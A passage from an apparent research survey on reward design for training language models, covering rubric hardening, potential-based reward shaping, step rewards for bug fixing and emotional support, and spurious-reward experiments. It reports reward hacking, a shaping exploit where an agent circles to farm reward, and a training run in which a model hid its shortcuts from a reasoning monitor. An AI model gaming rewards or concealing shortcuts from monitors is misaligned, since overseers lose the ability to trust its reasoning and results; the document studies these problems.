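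*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, the method that deals most directly with omissions. It tests a rubric before training begins. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the revision adds a check on the location.

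With RubricArmor's rubrics, a judge picked the better of two answers 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best alternative and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. The researchers then trained three policies and measured each in five ways, and RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 cases. The judge's accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing out a faulty answer.

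This is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the researchers did not track a separate measure of quality during training. The method also relies on the judge to detect a fault once it appears. For the supplier report, the attacking model would have to generate a recommendation that favours the main competitor's subsidiary, and the judge would have to identify that as a fault. Training may still lead the policy to a fault that no attacking model generated.

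### Would better judges remove the problem or postpone it?

The 2022 formula implies that better judges only postpone the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues' result with the strong judge is more encouraging, since the judge's share of wrong new credit showed no upward trend over the whole run, but the run may have been too short to tell. In Gao and colleagues' experiments without a drift penalty, the distance d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If it did so here too, the strong judge's medical run ended at only about twice the distance at which quality had peaked with the weak judge. In the worked example, reducing β by a fifth moved the peak to 1.6 times its original distance. If training had continued, quality under the strong judge could therefore have begun to decline soon afterward.

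The strong judge was also much larger than the policy, with 120 billion parameters against 7 billion. A company training its most capable model has no stronger model to use as a judge.

A longer experiment could settle whether better judges remove the problem or only postpone it. Researchers would train the same policy against several judges of increasing strength, until it was at least five times as far from the original model as when quality peaked with the weakest judge. At regular distances, specialists who have not seen the rubric would compare the policy's work with the original model's, without knowing which is which. If quality eventually falls with every judge, and only the distance of the peak changes, better judges postpone the problem. If quality levels off and stays there once the judge is strong enough, they remove it, at least for that policy. The researchers would need to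 repeat the experiment with a policy as capable as the strongest judge, because developers face that situation with their best models.

Testing for incomplete rubrics requires a separate comparison that keeps the judge the same and changes the rubrics. The researchers could raise the weight on things to avoid from 8.6% to, say, a third, and retrain the medical model. If specialists then preferred the retrained model to the original, the old weights were the problem. If they still preferred the original, the rubrics must be missing something that specialists notice but have not written down.

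## Can steps be rewarded before anyone has defined a good result?

Purchasing specialists who can't say what a rubric leaves out can still tell that opening the current price list is a sensible step and relying on last year's prices isn't. A team might reward sensible steps now and decide later what makes a finished report good. If that worked, assigning credit would be a separate problem from defining a good result, and the team could make progress on it first.

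Reward shaping means adding rewards during a task to make learning faster. Researchers used it long before language models existed, and they had already found that it can teach the wrong thing.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent had to learn to balance and to find its way at the same time, so it would seldom have reached the goal by chance. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

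In the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a line of four positions with the goal at the right-hand end. The last move earns 100 points and every other move loses 1. A designer then adds a bonus of 3 points for each of the three earlier moves to the right. Each of those moves now earns 2 points and a move to the left still loses 1, so a bicycle that goes back and forth gains 1 point every two moves. Riding straight to the goal earns 106 points, but with no time limit, going back and forth eventually earns more.

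The fix is to take the bonus back when the bicycle retreats. Moving left then loses 4 points, and one move in each direction loses 2 points in total, as it would without the bonus.

### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, it earns the bonus

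F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is best with these bonuses if and only if it is best without them.

For a task that ends, the proof only requires adding up the bonuses along a path. If an attempt passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the bonuses come to

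[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, and the same happens at every later state. Only the two ends survive:

total bonus = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of the task, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't control where it starts, so every attempt gains or loses the same amount, whatever its length or route. Each policy's average total therefore shifts by that amount too, and the best policy stays the same. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks towards 0 as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within some limit.

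The same cancellation happens partway through a task. From any state s, the remaining bonuses add up to −Φ(s), whichever action the agent takes next. Credit compares two actions from the same state, so the −Φ(s) drops out. Bonuses of this form don't change the true credit of any action, so the most they can do is make it easier to estimate.

The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace an earlier version of the result to Porteus in 1975. Ng and colleagues added a partial converse: without knowing more about the task, a designer can't be sure that a bonus of any other kind will leave the best policy unchanged. Other bonuses may still be harmless in a particular task. For example, a one-time bonus of 0.001 doesn't change the best policy if that policy is ahead by more than 0.001. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) later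 identified every change to a reward that keeps the best policies of a given task.

### Bonuses for the supplier report

A designer could give the supplier report three stages before the end, with no discounting (γ = 1).

| Stage | Potential | Bonus on reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent receives the request | 0 | – |
| It has opened every current price list | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0 = +0.3 |
| It has completed the price table | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 |
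| It submits the report | 0 | 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 |

The bonuses sum to zero, so a report that the judge model scores at 0.8 still earns 0.8 in total. An agent that deletes its table and rebuilds it loses and then regains 0.4.

These bonuses have no effect on GRPO in its basic form, because it adds up all the rewards from each attempt and compares the totals. They matter only to an algorithm that credits each action with the rewards that follow it. Once the table is complete, the rewards still to come total 0.8 − 0.7 = +0.1 for report D and 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5 for report A. The potential acts as a baseline for each stage, so the agent's actions after finishing the table count as slightly better than expected in D and much worse than expected in A.

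In report A, this penalizes the later steps for an earlier mistake, because the misread price was already in the table and the table's potential should have been lower than 0.7. But the same 0.7 is subtracted whatever the agent does next, so over many attempts the error in the potential doesn't favour one action over another. A bad potential therefore makes training take more attempts, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

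A flat bonus of 0.3 per citation lacks this protection. If report A contains five citations and report D two, A scores 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7 and D scores 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Training would then favour the report with the wrong supplier, and the agent could raise its reward further by citing the same price list again. The designer can make the bonus safe by treating 0.3 times the number of citations as a potential. The agent would then gain 1.5 while writing report A and lose 1.5 on submitting it.

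### A faster route to the wrong target

The theorem applies to any final reward, including a bad one. If the judge model overrates report A at 0.9 and gives report D 0.8, adding the bonuses still leaves A ahead by 0.1. If the shaping works well, the policy learns to write reports like A sooner.

Choosing a useful potential also requires some idea of the final reward. Any potential is safe, but Klassen says the ideal one is the highest total reward the agent can expect from each state. With that potential, the agent can tell from the next reward alone whether an action was a mistake. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, an agent crossed a grid where each step had a reward of −1 and a move succeeded about 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight moves away had a potential of −10. They could write that formula because they knew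 where the goal was and the reward for each step.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for several standard algorithms that store an estimated value for every action, adding these bonuses has the same effect throughout learning as starting from better estimates. Shaping gives such a learner a head start on predicting the final reward, so it still depends on having one.

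The 0.3 and 0.7 in the supplier example are likewise guesses about the score the judge will give. If that judge overrates fluent writing, the potential that speeds up learning the most assigns a high value to a fluent draft, even one with a misread price. A designer who tunes the potential for fast training will build the judge's mistake into it.

### Where step rewards come from

Developers of language models rarely write potentials by hand. They get step rewards from people, a judge model, or a model trained to predict results.

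| Source | How a step gets its score | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | People mark steps as sound or unsound, and a model learns to predict the marks | An opinion about what a sound step is |
| Sampled continuations | The policy finishes the task several times from the same point, and a model learns to predict how often it succeeds | A way to score finished attempts |
| Learning from past attempts | A model learns to predict the final result from the early part of an attempt | A stock of attempts with known results |
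| Judge model | The judge reads the step and applies written criteria | The criteria |

The methods in the two middle rows need a final reward because it supplies their training data. The methods in the other two rows work without one, but only because someone has already decided which steps are good.

Rewarding each step with the predicted chance of success, rather than the change in that prediction, lets an agent collect reward without making progress, as in the bicycle example. An agent that receives 0.75 at every step for having a 75% chance of success can collect 7.5 by staying where it is for ten steps.

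*From Reasoning to Agentic* warns that judges and step-reward models produce only proxies for credit until someone checks them against what happens when the policy continues from the same point. For example, a judge may rate a search as thorough even if the report might have turned out the same without it. The paper also distinguishes reward shaping from credit assignment, because shaping gives a helpful signal without estimating how much an action contributed to the result.

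Training can also change what a model writes about a step without improving the step. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A model can avoid such a penalty by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning, and it still keeps whatever the shortcut earns in the final reward.

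### Predicting a test result from unfinished work

Software agents offer a good trial of step rewards because tests eventually show whether a prediction was right. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to fix bugs without letting it finish. Their method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), works as follows:

1. For each training task, a strong model compares old attempts that passed the tests with old attempts that failed, looking only at the early part of each.
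2. It writes a rubric for that task, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug before editing anything.
3. A new version of the rubric replaces the old one only if its scores agree better with the test results. The researchers then search for the criterion weights that agree best.
4. During training, the policy makes several new attempts and stops each one after a fixed number of turns.
5. A judge model scores the unfinished attempts with the rubric, and each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average. If the judge cannot tell the attempts apart, the method discards the group and samples another.

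The trained model fixed 51.6% of the bugs in a test set, slightly more than the 49.7% fixed by a model that finished every attempt and learned from the test results. Its training used 52.7% fewer tokens, though that figure excludes the work of producing the old attempts and writing the rubrics. The saving is still considerable for a team that already has many old attempts.

With the weights that the strong model first assigned, the rubric ranked the better of two unfinished attempts first in 66.41% of held-out pairs. Reweighting in step 3 raised this to 72.88%. The strong model tended to choose sensible criteria but give too much weight to secondary ones, and only the test results showed which criteria those were.

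In the reinforcement learning experiments, the rubric agreed with the tests on only about 60% to 65% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Surprisingly, it still trained the model as well as the tests did. This may be because a test gives zero both to an attempt that found the faulty file and to one that browsed at random, while the rubric scores them differently. Yao and colleagues conclude that the two signals are not interchangeable and suggest combining them.

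The test results shaped every rubric, so the policy learned from them indirectly even though it never ran the tests during training. In preliminary experiments, rubrics that a weaker model wrote without using a task's results could not match training on the tests. For this kind of task, then, good step rewards came from an existing definition of success.

The definition of a good result can come from similar tasks. In a separate experiment without training, CER generated its rubrics from lessons about other bugs whose results were known, and used them to guide a search through unfinished attempts. With one large model, the attempt it selected fixed the bug 67.6% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the best rival method and 58.6% for a random choice. Picking a successful attempt whenever there was one would have given 76.2%. However, success is defined the same way in all of these tasks,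 as passing the tests. A company could draw similar lessons from old supplier reports only if somebody had already marked those reports as good or bad in a way the company trusted.

### Step rewards for emotional support

No test can show whether a conversation has comforted someone, so emotional support is closer to the supplier report. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, trained models for it in conversations with a simulated user. They describe the user's unmet needs with three numbers. One is for being understood, one for emotional comfort and one for encouragement to act. A judge model reads each reply and adjusts the numbers, and all three are zero when the user has everything they need. The distance from that point is

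φ = √(x² + y² + z²)

and each reply earns the amount by which it reduces the distance. If a reply takes the user from (2, 3, 6) to (2, 1, 2), the distance falls from 7 to 3 and the reply earns 4. A later reply that made the user feel misunderstood would increase the distance and earn a negative reward. The researchers also tried a reward based on the distance itself. It worked less well, because a poor reply late in a successful conversation still scored highly.

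Restoring a saved state and trying other replies would take a lot of computation here, and two conversations with the same user rarely match after the first reply. MICA therefore uses two rougher comparisons within each group of four conversations. The first compares a reply's immediate reward with those of all replies in the group. The second compares the rewards from that turn onwards with those of the other conversations from the same turn. The advantage is the average of the two.

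The table shows scores on EMPA, the benchmark the training environment is based on. GRPO received the same step rewards, summed over each conversation. A third method used each reply's immediate reward but ignored its later effects.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Immediate rewards only | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
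| Qwen3, 14 billion | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

All the methods trained on the same judge's opinion of what helped the user and differed mainly in how they assigned credit. MICA beat GRPO by 8 to 30 points. This is good evidence that credit assignment is a separate difficulty even in a task that cannot be checked automatically, and that assigning credit better can help even without a better judge.

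MICA's lead over GRPO was only 1.1 to 3.0 points on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence that played no part in training. The gain was larger on EMPA, but EMPA uses the same three needs as the training reward, so much of that gain may come from learning what EMPA counts as support.

MICA takes its formula from reward shaping, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply because there is no separate final reward and the potential does not return to a fixed value when the conversation ends. A conversation that starts at a distance of 7 and ends at 3 earns 4 in total, while one that ends at 0 earns 7. If the potential did return to a fixed value, all conversations with that user would earn the same total and the policy would have nothing to learn. (The method also discounts later rewards slightly, which favours early progress.) The step rewards therefore together define a good result as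 one in which the judge considers the user's three needs met.

Zhang and colleagues trained with three different judges to test how much the results depended on the judge. Changing the judge changed any given model's average EMPA score by at most 2.7 points. The judges gave different amounts of reward but mostly agreed on which needs a reply had met. However, they all applied the same three-part definition, so if comforting someone sometimes means saying little, or telling them something they don't want to hear, all three could miss it. Testing with a simulated user can't settle whether the definition is right either, because its designers chose the user's needs.

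The researchers also acknowledge that few real tasks come with a judgement on every step. For the supplier report, a designer could copy the method by choosing three scales, such as accurate prices, sufficient evidence and sound reasoning, and having a judge update the scores after each action. Those scales would be the company's definition of a good report, even if no one had discussed them that way.

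### When the goal can wait

Assigning credit to steps depends on how a good result is defined, but not the reverse. A team can define a good report without knowing which actions produce one. It can also develop methods for assigning credit using any available final score, but the credit they calculate applies only to that score. If the score changes, the team has to recalculate the credit, and some actions once rated good will be rated bad.

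Some steps are an exception because they help under every definition that people are seriously considering. Suppose the manager and the head of production have not agreed on w, the share of the final score that should depend on price, with the rest depending on reliable delivery. For a fixed policy, credit combines in the same proportions as the scores it comes from:

credit = w × (credit for price) + (1 − w) × (credit for reliability)

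The team could measure both kinds of credit by replaying an action and scoring the resulting reports twice. The figures here are invented.

| Action | Credit for price | Credit for reliability | Combined credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the current price list | +0.3 | +0.1 | positive for every w |
| Proposing slower delivery in return for a discount | +0.2 | −0.3 | positive only if w is above 0.6 |

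The team can reward opening the price list before the manager and the head of production settle their argument, ideally with a bonus that is subtracted at the end of the run. The same is probably true of checking that figures match their source and running a calculation correctly, which make up a good part of the agent's 40 actions. Until the two agree on w, though, the team cannot use replay to decide whether to encourage the discount proposal. Neither of their scores takes account of who owns a supplier, so an agent that looks up the owner gets no reward for it at any value of w.

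## Which changes results more, the reward or the learning algorithm?

If the reward is the harder part of reinforcement learning, changing it should affect the results more than changing the algorithm. Researchers have varied both, but seldom in the same experiment and mostly on tasks that a program can check. On those tasks, a badly wrong reward can hurt results more than a second-rate algorithm. The evidence doesn't yet show which choice matters more when both the reward and the algorithm are sensible.

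### One algorithm and three rewards

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They kept the model, data and GRPO settings the same and changed only the reward. The strict version gave 1 for an answer that matched the reference word for word and 0 for anything else. The second gave partial credit for shared words, so "Curie" would score 0.67 when the reference was "Marie Curie". The third added a minimum of 0.1 for answers that were entirely wrong but in the right format.

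| Reward | Average exact-match score | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.092 | – |
| Exact match only | 0.271 | 0.249 to 0.301 |
| Partial credit | 0.305 | 0.283 to 0.318 |
| Partial credit with a floor for format | 0.307 | 0.292 to 0.322 |

The strict reward produced the fewest exact matches, although it gave credit only for exact matches. This is probably because GRPO learns from differences between the scores in a group of attempts. Early in training, about 4.6% of attempts matched the reference. If every attempt had that chance, 79% of groups of five would contain no match, and GRPO would learn nothing from them. Partial credit can still give five wrong answers different scores. Jayadas and colleagues did not record the scores within each group, so they could not test this explanation directly.

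The ranking may also depend on when training stops. One run with the strict reward rose from 0.249 to 0.318 with longer training. Jayadas and colleagues also cite a study of larger models that found the opposite ranking, because a model trained on partial credit stopped giving answers.

All three rewards define a perfect answer the same way, but they differ in how much GRPO can learn from imperfect ones. The experiment therefore shows that the reward matters, but not that a good answer is hard to define. A change to the algorithm, such as sampling 32 attempts per question instead of five, might also have solved the problem, because only about 22% of groups would then contain no match.

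### One reward and many algorithms

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did the reverse. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) training models, mainly on mathematics problems with known answers. They describe each run by a curve that gives the score after C hours of computing:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

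R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling the score approaches, M is the point at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score climbs. Suppose a model starts at 0.30, has a ceiling of 0.61, and makes half of its gain in the first 2,000 hours. After 4,000 hours it scores 0.51 if B is 1 and 0.55 if B is 2, but with enough computing the score approaches 0.61 in either case. If the ceiling were 0.52, more computing could not raise the score above 0.52.

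| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Formula that turns advantages into updates | raised the ceiling |
| Less rounding in the model's last layer | raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Larger batches or longer answers | raised the ceiling but slowed early progress |
| Larger model | raised the ceiling and passed the small model with a sixth of the computing |
| Writing new attempts while the model updates | saved computing |
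| Way of scaling the advantages | made little difference |

Rounding has a surprisingly large effect. The software that writes the attempts and the software that updates the model round numbers differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for each word. GRPO's updates depend on the ratio between those probabilities. The ceilings varied by about 0.02 across repeat runs of one recipe, so a rise of 0.09 is unlikely to be chance.

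Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices and undid them one at a time. Most of the resulting versions reached a similar ceiling, which suggests that one good choice can partly make up for the lack of another. The ceiling may not matter to many teams. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), scores usually level off only late in training, after most budgets would run out. A team that stops earlier benefits just as much from a choice that only saves computing as from one that raises the ceiling.

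The scaling finding may not apply to tasks like the supplier report, because a program produced the scores in these experiments, so there was no noise from a judge model to amplify.

Simpler methods sometimes do as well as GRPO or better. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared algorithms on school mathematics using Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0%, imitation of worked solutions 54.4%, DPO 49.1%, and SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO, 38.7%. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first at 85.8% and imitation last at 76.4%, but Li did not test GRPO at that size. None of 20 DPO variants reliably beat the original.

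The choice of algorithm hardly affected results on other tasks. Among five algorithms tested at 1.5 billion parameters, the best beat the worst by 19.3 points on the school problems but by only 0.54 points on harder competition problems. Part of the 19.3-point gap may reflect formatting, because Li counted only answers in a set format. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under that rule but 62.9% under a looser one.

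### Changing both on the same task

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, changed both the reward and the algorithm on a single task, so their effects can be compared directly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to filter and transform a range of whole numbers and report a count, a sum or a similar result. Chaudhry compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples many answers, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. Both methods had 19,200 attempts at the same 100 prompts.

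| Algorithm | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 67.3% |
| GRPO | correct answer | 78.8% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | correct answer | 69.6% |
| GRPO | any clearly stated answer | 63.7% |
| GRPO | coin toss | 47.7% |

Replacing the algorithm lowered the score by 9 points, while rewarding any clearly stated answer lowered it by 15 and rewarding at random lowered it by 31. These results are weak evidence that the reward matters more, because the alternatives were not equally reasonable. Chaudhry tried nine settings for the replacement algorithm and kept the best, but nobody would choose to reward at random. An algorithm that applied its updates backwards would also have been disastrous. Each of the two bad rewards was run only once.

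GRPO's advantage came mostly from hard problems, where it doubled accuracy from 29% to 58%. Imitating correct answers did not improve accuracy on those problems, partly because only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept for imitation came from hard prompts. GRPO also learns from failed attempts and keeps sampling from the model as it improves. On a related set of prompts, drawing new samples three times closed about 30% of the gap between the two methods.

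### When random rewards improve a model

Rewarding a model at random does not always make it worse. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each of five rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
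| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random scores can produce nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct ones, which suggests that the reward is not the bottleneck, but this result did not hold for every model. Random and wrong-answer rewards generally left Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models unchanged or made them worse. The result also weakened on questions from a 2025 competition, written after the models' training data was collected. There, correct rewards were clearly ahead, and the others changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

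Shao, Li and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the Qwen model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered one Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

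It is less clear why random rewards strengthen a habit, since on average they push every answer up as often as down. Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which stops GRPO from pushing a word's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96 in one round, but a word at 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. They argue that this difference favours whatever the model already tends to do. Without clipping, their runs improved or declined by chance.

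*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes this. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of words, and the Qwen model often did better without it. They also found gains from random rewards in other strong models. A Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek's R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% before training collapsed, while a smaller Qwen model gained much less. They conclude that strong models benefit because most of their attempts are already correct. Their calculation shows why training is steadier in that case, but it does not explain the improvement, because the average push towards correct answers is still zero.

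Memorised test questions may explain part of it. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark without memorised questions, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of working them out. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that the starting scores in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, differ from official or standardised ones, and a starting score that is too low makes any training look better.

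Memorised questions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an early version of OLMo 2 was trained with random rewards on meaningless strings instead of questions. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, as long as the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random or wrong rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic puzzle, so the effect depends on the task as well as the model.

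Chaudhry found that random rewards lowered accuracy by about 20 points on number problems generated by a program. This result fits both the clipping and the memory explanations. The model could not have memorised the problems, and the training recipe used only one update per batch, which should leave nothing to clip.

Because of these results, a higher score after training with a new rubric is weaker evidence that the rubric itself helped. The training may only have strengthened a useful behavior the model already had. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training runs with random rewards as a control, and studies of rubrics need them too.

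### Replacing the algorithm with a language model

If the reward is the hard part, it should be possible to replace the algorithm once someone has supplied a reward. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLM’s sufficient policy optimizers for sequential RL tasks?*, tested this with a method called PromptPO:

1. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, reads a description of what the agent can observe and do, along with the code of the reward function.
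2. It writes ten policies as short Python programs.
3. The programs run in the environment and the reward function scores them.
4. The language model reads the best program and its results, then writes ten new ones.

PromptPO matched or beat the best standard algorithm in 15 of 19 environments, including mazes, robot arms and a simulated pandemic. In 11 of them it needed less than a tenth as much interaction with the environment. It did worse on the other four, which are movement tasks where the policy must set the force at each joint.

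This supports the view that the algorithm is replaceable, but only when the reward is already written as readable code. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suspect that PromptPO would struggle if the reward were a neural network, such as a judge model. If the reward were a rubric, a language model could read it, but no short program could write a good supplier report. The comparison also favours PromptPO because Gemini started with extensive knowledge, while the standard algorithms had none.

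Even with a correct reward, the algorithms sometimes failed to find the right behaviour. On two grid boards, the agent had to visit two particular cells in a set order before reaching the goal gave any reward. Neither PromptPO nor the standard algorithms discovered this rule. PromptPO succeeded once the researchers explained it.

### Why the effects are hard to compare

Changing the small search agent's reward changed its score by 3.6 points, while less rounding raised Khatri and colleagues' ceiling by 9 points. The models and tasks were different, and a point is easier to gain on some tests than on others, so the larger gain doesn't mean that rounding matters more than the reward. The size of each effect also depends on which alternatives the researchers chose, as the coin toss shows.

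The few results from non-verifiable tasks are mixed. A stronger judge greatly reduced incorrect credit for medical answers when the algorithm stayed the same. In the emotional-support experiments, better credit assignment mattered far more than the choice of judge. However, the researchers never varied the definition of support, which may be the hardest part of the reward to get right. Most other evidence that better algorithms help, such as HCAPO's gains on household tasks, comes from tasks whose outcomes can be checked reliably.

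An inaccurate reward can also make a worse algorithm look better. If quality peaks and then falls during training against a weak judge, a slow algorithm may end near the peak while a fast one goes well past it in the same time. The slow algorithm then produces better reports only because it is worse at raising the judge's score. With an accurate judge, the fast one could produce the better reports.

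### An experiment that would compare them fairly

A fair experiment has to combine every reward with every algorithm. It also has to choose the alternatives in a way that doesn't favour either side. For the supplier report, it could work like this:

1. Four teams each design a reward with the same budget and the same access to purchasing specialists.
2. Four other teams each choose an algorithm and tune it on a different writing task, so that nobody fits an algorithm to one of the rewards.
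3. The researchers train two starting models from different families with all 16 combinations, running each combination twice with equal computing. They also run each algorithm with random rewards.
4. On 100 new requests, specialists who helped with none of the rewards compare each trained model's report with a fixed reference report, without knowing which is which. They repeat this at several points in training.
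5. The researchers compare how much the average results vary between rewards with how much they vary between algorithms.

Averages alone could hide the most useful result, so the table gives invented figures for how often specialists prefer the model's report with two of the rewards and two of the algorithms.

| Reward | Simple algorithm | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | 50% | 46% |
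| Careful rubric | 58% | 70% |

On average, the better reward adds 16 points and the better algorithm adds 4. But the effect of the better algorithm depends on the reward: it adds 12 points with the careful rubric and loses 4 with the weak judge. Researchers who tested only with the weak judge would conclude that the better algorithm doesn't help.

The two starting models matter for a similar reason. *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?* (Yuze Gao, 2026) used a simulation to compare rewarding correct answers with rewarding the model's most common answer. Rewarding correct answers added 34.8 points when the most common answer was right 35% of the time, but only 0.7 points when it was right 80% of the time. The simulation shows how a strong starting model can make a reward look unimportant, but it cannot explain the Qwen results because random rewards had no effect in it.

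For each starting model, each reward's average would come from eight runs and 800 comparisons. Its standard error would be about 1.8 points, not counting differences between repeat runs, and the small search agent's scores varied by up to 5 points between runs with the same reward. The main experiment would need 6,400 comparisons at each point in training, which would take specialists a lot of time.

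The specialists would also need to agree beforehand on how to weigh price against reliability. Otherwise one reward could score higher than another because of who marked its reports.

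## Do skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to the rest?

Training on mathematics and code can use automatic, accurate checks. If the skills learned this way carry over to advice, writing and research, it matters less that a good reward for those tasks is hard to build. A company that wanted better supplier reports, for example, could avoid most of the work of building a reward for them.

### The case for expecting transfer

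Optimists expect general habits to carry over. An agent trained on software problems can learn to read the documentation before writing code, run the tests, and go back when something fails. The same habits would help with the supplier report. In report A the agent misread a price table, and a habit of rechecking figures might have caught the mistake even if nobody had rewarded the agent for checking a price.

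Karpathy has described some of these habits in remarks quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. In December 2025, he wrote that models trained on mathematics and code puzzles "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. Two months later, he credited a sudden improvement in coding agents to better quality, long-term coherence and tenacity. Coherence learned on code could be useful elsewhere, because an agent that loses track of its work after 20 actions can't finish a report that takes 40.

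An agent can't learn from training on mathematics how many late deliveries this company would accept for a cheaper box. But the manager could tell a capable agent that in a sentence, without building a reward function.

### Why coding improved faster than writing

In April 2026, Karpathy pointed out that OpenAI's free voice mode fumbled very simple questions while its best paid coding model could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. He said fields like coding have progressed rapidly partly because they have explicit rewards, such as whether unit tests pass, whereas writing is much harder to judge. The other reason he gave is that these fields are worth more to business customers, so the largest part of the team works on them.

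The point about rewards restates verifier's law and supports the pessimists. If skills carried over fully, writing would have kept up with coding even without a reward of its own. The point about business value leaves more room for transfer, since writing may have lagged only because fewer people worked on it. Karpathy's remarks don't separate these causes. The voice mode is also a poor comparison, since Willison notes that it runs on a much older and weaker model.

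*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes an attempt to learn a reward that recognises expert writing, on the grounds that models optimised without a verifier tend to produce "fluent but low-quality text". A separate reward for writing would be less necessary if training on mathematics were enough to teach models to write well, but the project does not measure how much skill carries over from mathematics to writing.

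### Training on mathematics and testing on conversation

In a controlled study, *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model on different tasks and tested every copy on both checkable and open-ended tasks. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters and had not yet been trained as an assistant. Two copies trained with PPO under the same settings. One practised on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, with a program checking its answers, and the other on 5,000 open-ended chat prompts, with a reward model scoring its responses. Two more copies learned by imitation, one from 5,000 worked mathematics solutions and the other from 5,000 conversations.

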